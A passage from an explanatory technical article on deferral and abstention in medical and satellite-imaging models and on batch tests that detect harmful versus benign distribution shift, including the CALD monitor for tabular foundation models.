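| SNGP-style | APTOS | APTOS | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Bayesian | DDR | DDR | 129 | 72 | 103 |
| SNGP-style | APTOS | DDR | 616 | 519 | 493 |

Deferral worked on APTOS but helped less on DDR, where the Bayesian layer still missed about 10 percent of the diseased patients it accepted. When Mardhani moved the APTOS model to DDR without retraining, deferring its most uncertain cases left more missed patients than random deferral would have, because the model was confident about too many of the patients it missed. Its overall error rate still fell slightly, from 40.1 to 38.5 percent, because it deferred many of its false alarms.

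The model accepted 129 APTOS patients with referable disease and missed none of them, but with so few patients the true miss rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The figures also come from validation images, which developers normally use to choose between versions of a model, so they may be too favourable.

Mardhani compared deferral with simply lowering the threshold for calling a photograph positive. With a threshold of 0.20, the APTOS model also missed nobody with referable disease, but it flagged 67 patients without it. With deferral, it flagged only 14 of those. Mardhani sees this as a clear advantage, but deferral saves work only if reviewing a photograph takes less work than a referral. The lower threshold flags 221 of the 366 patients, while deferral flags 143 and sends another 73 for review, or 216 altogether. If a doctor sees all the deferred patients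 as well as the flagged ones, the workload is almost the same.

On DDR, the better-calibrated layer was also slightly worse at ranking cases. The Bayesian layer in the table had an ECE of 0.0097, less than half the ordinary softmax layer's 0.0223, but its AUROC for the disease was 0.863, against 0.869.

### Fires, floods and landslides

The failed transfer to DDR raises the question of whether signals of unfamiliarity can improve abstention. *SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of these signals on stored satellite images, using a foundation model pretrained on images from 250,000 places. The paper proposes the method as a first filter for disaster mapping that would send doubtful maps to human analysts, but the study did not deploy it.

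The model had to mark the pixels in each image that showed burn scars, floods or landslides. The researchers scored each map by its F1:

F1 = 2 × correctly marked pixels / (marked pixels + pixels that should be marked)

A map counted as a failure if its F1 was below 0.6, or below 0.5 for landslides, which are harder. The model failed on 33 percent of the burn-scar images, 21 percent of the flood images and 53 percent of the landslide images.

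The first kind of signal, input novelty, compares a place with the pretraining data. It includes features such as elevation, slope and forest cover, expressed as percentiles of their pretraining values, and the density of pretraining images nearby. The second, embedding novelty, is based on 64 clusters of pretraining embeddings. It measures how far a new embedding lies from the nearest cluster centre, both in absolute terms and relative to the other centres. Lehmann and colleagues' results on 16 encoders had suggested such a detector. The third, predictive uncertainty, is measured by the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions and by the mutual information, which rises when the members disagree.

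A decision tree at most three levels deep used the signals to accept or reject each image. One tree for burn scars first rejected images whose embeddings were unfamiliar, then those on which the ensemble's members disagreed. An analyst can read such a tree and see why it rejected an image.

The researchers also trained trees with some of the signals removed. The table gives the resulting AURC, where an error is a failed map.

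| Signals given to the tree | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Input novelty | 0.351 | 0.205 | 0.604 |
| Embedding novelty | 0.198 | 0.210 | 0.494 |
| Predictive uncertainty | 0.138 | 0.104 | 0.412 |
| Embedding novelty and uncertainty | 0.130 | 0.104 | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.160 | 0.114 | 0.392 |

Predictive uncertainty caught the most failures on every task. Embedding novelty alone caught many of the failures on burn scars, few on landslides and almost none on floods. Input novelty alone was no better than chance, and adding it to the other two made AURC worse on all three tasks. The differences were no larger than the variation between training runs for burn scars and landslides, but were much larger than it for floods.

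Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues judge novelty more favourably, based on how often the trees used each signal. Over 30 runs, mutual information appeared in every tree, the density of pretraining images in every flood tree, and distance to the nearest cluster in every landslide tree. But a tree can use a signal that doesn't help on new images, as the flood results show. The researchers acknowledge that the input features may add noise when data are scarce, but keep them because they help analysts understand a rejection.

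The combined system did well when it could reject half the images. On burn scars, 9 percent of the maps it accepted failed, compared with 13.7 percent using mutual information alone. If it had to accept 75 percent, at least one single signal did as well or better on every task. The landslide results are especially uncertain because the test set has only 68 images.

The study measures selective prediction and uses novelty as one input. It does not measure how well novelty distinguishes new places from familiar ones. The researchers deliberately left the ensemble's probabilities uncalibrated because only their order mattered.

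### Testing a batch of inputs

Mardhani's transferred model was wrong so often that the hospital using it would want a batch test to flag the new photographs as a group.

Suppose a score computed from the embedding has a standard deviation of 1 and a shift lowers its average by 0.2. For single inputs, the shift AUROC is

Φ(0.2 / √2) = 0.56

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An alarm that flags 5 percent of familiar inputs would flag only 7.4 percent of shifted ones. The average of 400 independent inputs, however, has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05, so the same shift is four standard errors. If the familiar average is known, a one-sided test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the batch average is more than 1.645 standard errors too low. Its power, the chance that it detects the shift, is

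Φ(4 − 1.645) = 0.99

If the average on familiar data is also estimated from a sample of 400, the difference between the two averages is less certain and the power falls to 0.88.

These figures hold only if the inputs are independent. If the 400 photographs are ten from each of 40 patients, and each patient's ten photographs get the same score, the batch contains only 40 independent values. A test that assumes 400 would then raise a false alarm about 30 percent of the time.

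A test of one average misses changes that leave that average alone, such as a wider spread. A two-sample test on embeddings can compare the whole distributions. One widely used statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), starts from a measure of how similar two embeddings x and y are:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2h²))

This is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones, and h sets the scale. The test then computes

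MMD² = average k within the reference set + average k within the new batch − 2 × average k between them

If the two sets come from the same distribution, embeddings are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the statistic is near zero. To set a threshold, a researcher can pool the sets, randomly split the pool into two groups of the original sizes many times, and recompute the statistic for each split. The test detects a shift if the original statistic exceeds 95 percent of the recomputed values.

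### Harmful and benign shift

With enough data, a batch test detects changes too small to matter. A shift of 0.02 standard deviations is as easy to detect in 40,000 inputs as a shift of 0.2 standard deviations is in 400 inputs. Large shifts can be harmless too. In the following example, a model identifies every sharp photograph correctly and gets every blurred one wrong.

| Photographs | Before | Benign shift | Harmful shift |
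|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and sharp | 40% | 70% | 25% |
| Dark and sharp | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Blurred | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 50% |

Both shifts move 30 percent of the photographs from one kind to another, but only one of them lowers accuracy. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give the general formula:

drop in accuracy = E[(r − 1) × e]

The average is over the old data, e is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right, and r is how many times as common a case becomes after the shift. In the harmful example, blurred photographs become 2.5 times as common, so accuracy drops by (2.5 − 1) × 0.20 = 0.30. A test on embeddings also responds to changes among the cases the model gets right, which contribute nothing to the drop.

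A change in the label rule, often called concept shift, can do great harm without changing the inputs. Mardhani counted retinopathy of grade 2 and above as referable. If a health service decided to refer grade 1 too, a model trained on the old rule would start missing patients. The photographs would be the same as before, so a test that uses only them would still have a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm. To notice the change, someone has to check the model's recent answers against current labels. If accuracy had fallen from 95 to 80 percent, a sample of 100 cases would contain about 20 errors instead of 5.

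### A monitor for tabular foundation models

Nguyen and colleagues designed a batch test meant to respond to harmful shifts and ignore benign ones. It monitors prior-fitted networks, which are foundation models for tabular data pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Such a network takes a labelled table and new rows as a single input and predicts the new rows' labels without further training. The researchers tested two of these networks, TabPFN and TabICL, on stored benchmark data.

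The test, called CALD, needs a set of familiar rows with known labels, the anchor set. It then works as follows:

1. Record the network's predictions for a batch of unlabelled rows.
2. Briefly fine-tune the network's final layers to predict the anchor labels correctly while giving low probability to the predictions from step 1.
3. Record the loss on the anchor set and restore the original weights.
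4. Repeat this for many batches known to be familiar, and raise an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is below the lowest 5 percent of theirs.

If the batch resembles the anchor set, the two training goals conflict because the network has to change its answers on some rows and keep them on very similar ones, so the anchor loss stays high. If the batch is different, the network can change its answers on the batch with less effect on the anchor set, and the anchor loss falls further.

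The guarantee against false alarms uses the same ranking argument as conformal prediction. With K familiar batches and a target rate α, the chance that a new familiar batch raises an alarm is at most

α + 1 / (K + 1)

For α = 0.05 and K = 50, this limit is about 7 percent, though the proof supports a tighter limit of 5 percent. The batches must come from the same distribution, and the user must fix all settings in advance. A hospital that ran the test every week at the 5 percent level could still expect two or three false alarms a year.

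This guarantee does not cover the main published results, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for each dataset partly by looking at batches they knew were shifted. They report that a single fixed rate detected shifts about equally well on average, with false-alarm rates close to the bound.

The guarantee that the test will detect a shift is much weaker. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the anchor loss is lower on average for shifted batches if the shift is extreme enough, but none of the ten benchmarks they checked met the proof's condition. They therefore measured the conflict between the two training goals directly and found it was weaker on shifted batches in nine of the ten, as the explanation predicts.

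They ran the test on 14 datasets and called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, the largest drop they would attribute to chance. The table averages the published rates over the seven harmful and seven benign shifts, with each method set to a 5 percent false-alarm rate on familiar batches.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
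| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 95% | 45% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |

MMD detected the harmful shifts but also raised an alarm for most of the benign ones, as expected from a test that doesn't measure accuracy. CALD did better, but its advantage over maximum softmax probability comes from one benign shift, in the Adult Income dataset, where the familiar rows describe men and the shifted rows describe women. CALD never raised an alarm there, while maximum softmax probability always did. On the other six benign shifts, maximum softmax probability raised no alarm 52 percent of the time and CALD with TabICL 50 percent.

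CALD was silent on Adult Income because, unexpectedly, the shifted batches had a higher anchor loss than familiar ones in most runs, and CALD raises an alarm only for low losses. Its silence may have been appropriate, because the network was more accurate on the shifted rows (91 percent, up from 82) and its answers may have been harder to change. But the same reversal occurred for TabICL on CelebA, a set of face photographs, and for TabPFN on census records from different states, where accuracy fell slightly. These are the pairs of network and dataset on which CALD was silent at least 97 percent of the time. On the remaining ten benign pairs, it was silent only a third of the time on average.

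When the patients in a hospital dataset changed from emergency to planned admissions, CALD falsely flagged at least 92 percent of the batches with either network, even though accuracy rose by 2.3 points. The cutoff for harm is also debatable. The shift in CelebA counts as benign because TabPFN's accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, from 95.2 to 90.8 percent, but its error rate nearly doubled, so some users would want an alarm.

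Nguyen and colleagues propose a second signal to filter out benign shifts. If a model's confidence is calibrated on the new batch, its average confidence estimates its accuracy on that batch without labels. The signal is the average probability the network gives to the correct labels of familiar rows, minus its average confidence on the new batch. CALD raises an alarm only if this difference is large.

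The subtraction is flawed because the two averages differ even without a shift. Suppose a two-class model always has a confidence of 0.80 and is right 80 percent of the time. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 in four cases out of five and 0.20 in the fifth, for an average of 0.68. The signal is then 0.68 − 0.80 = −0.12 when it should be zero. Subtracting the batch's average confidence from the measured accuracy on familiar rows would avoid this. Both versions still need confidence to be calibrated after the shift, which nobody can check without new labels.

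The researchers list several failures that they do not claim CALD catches: changes in the label rule, changes only in how common each class is, new classes, inputs designed to deceive the model, and errors such as a missing column. They also exclude miscalibration. If a model is right 80 percent of the time on familiar rows but always reports a confidence of 0.95, nothing should trigger an alarm from CALD, because the inputs have not changed.
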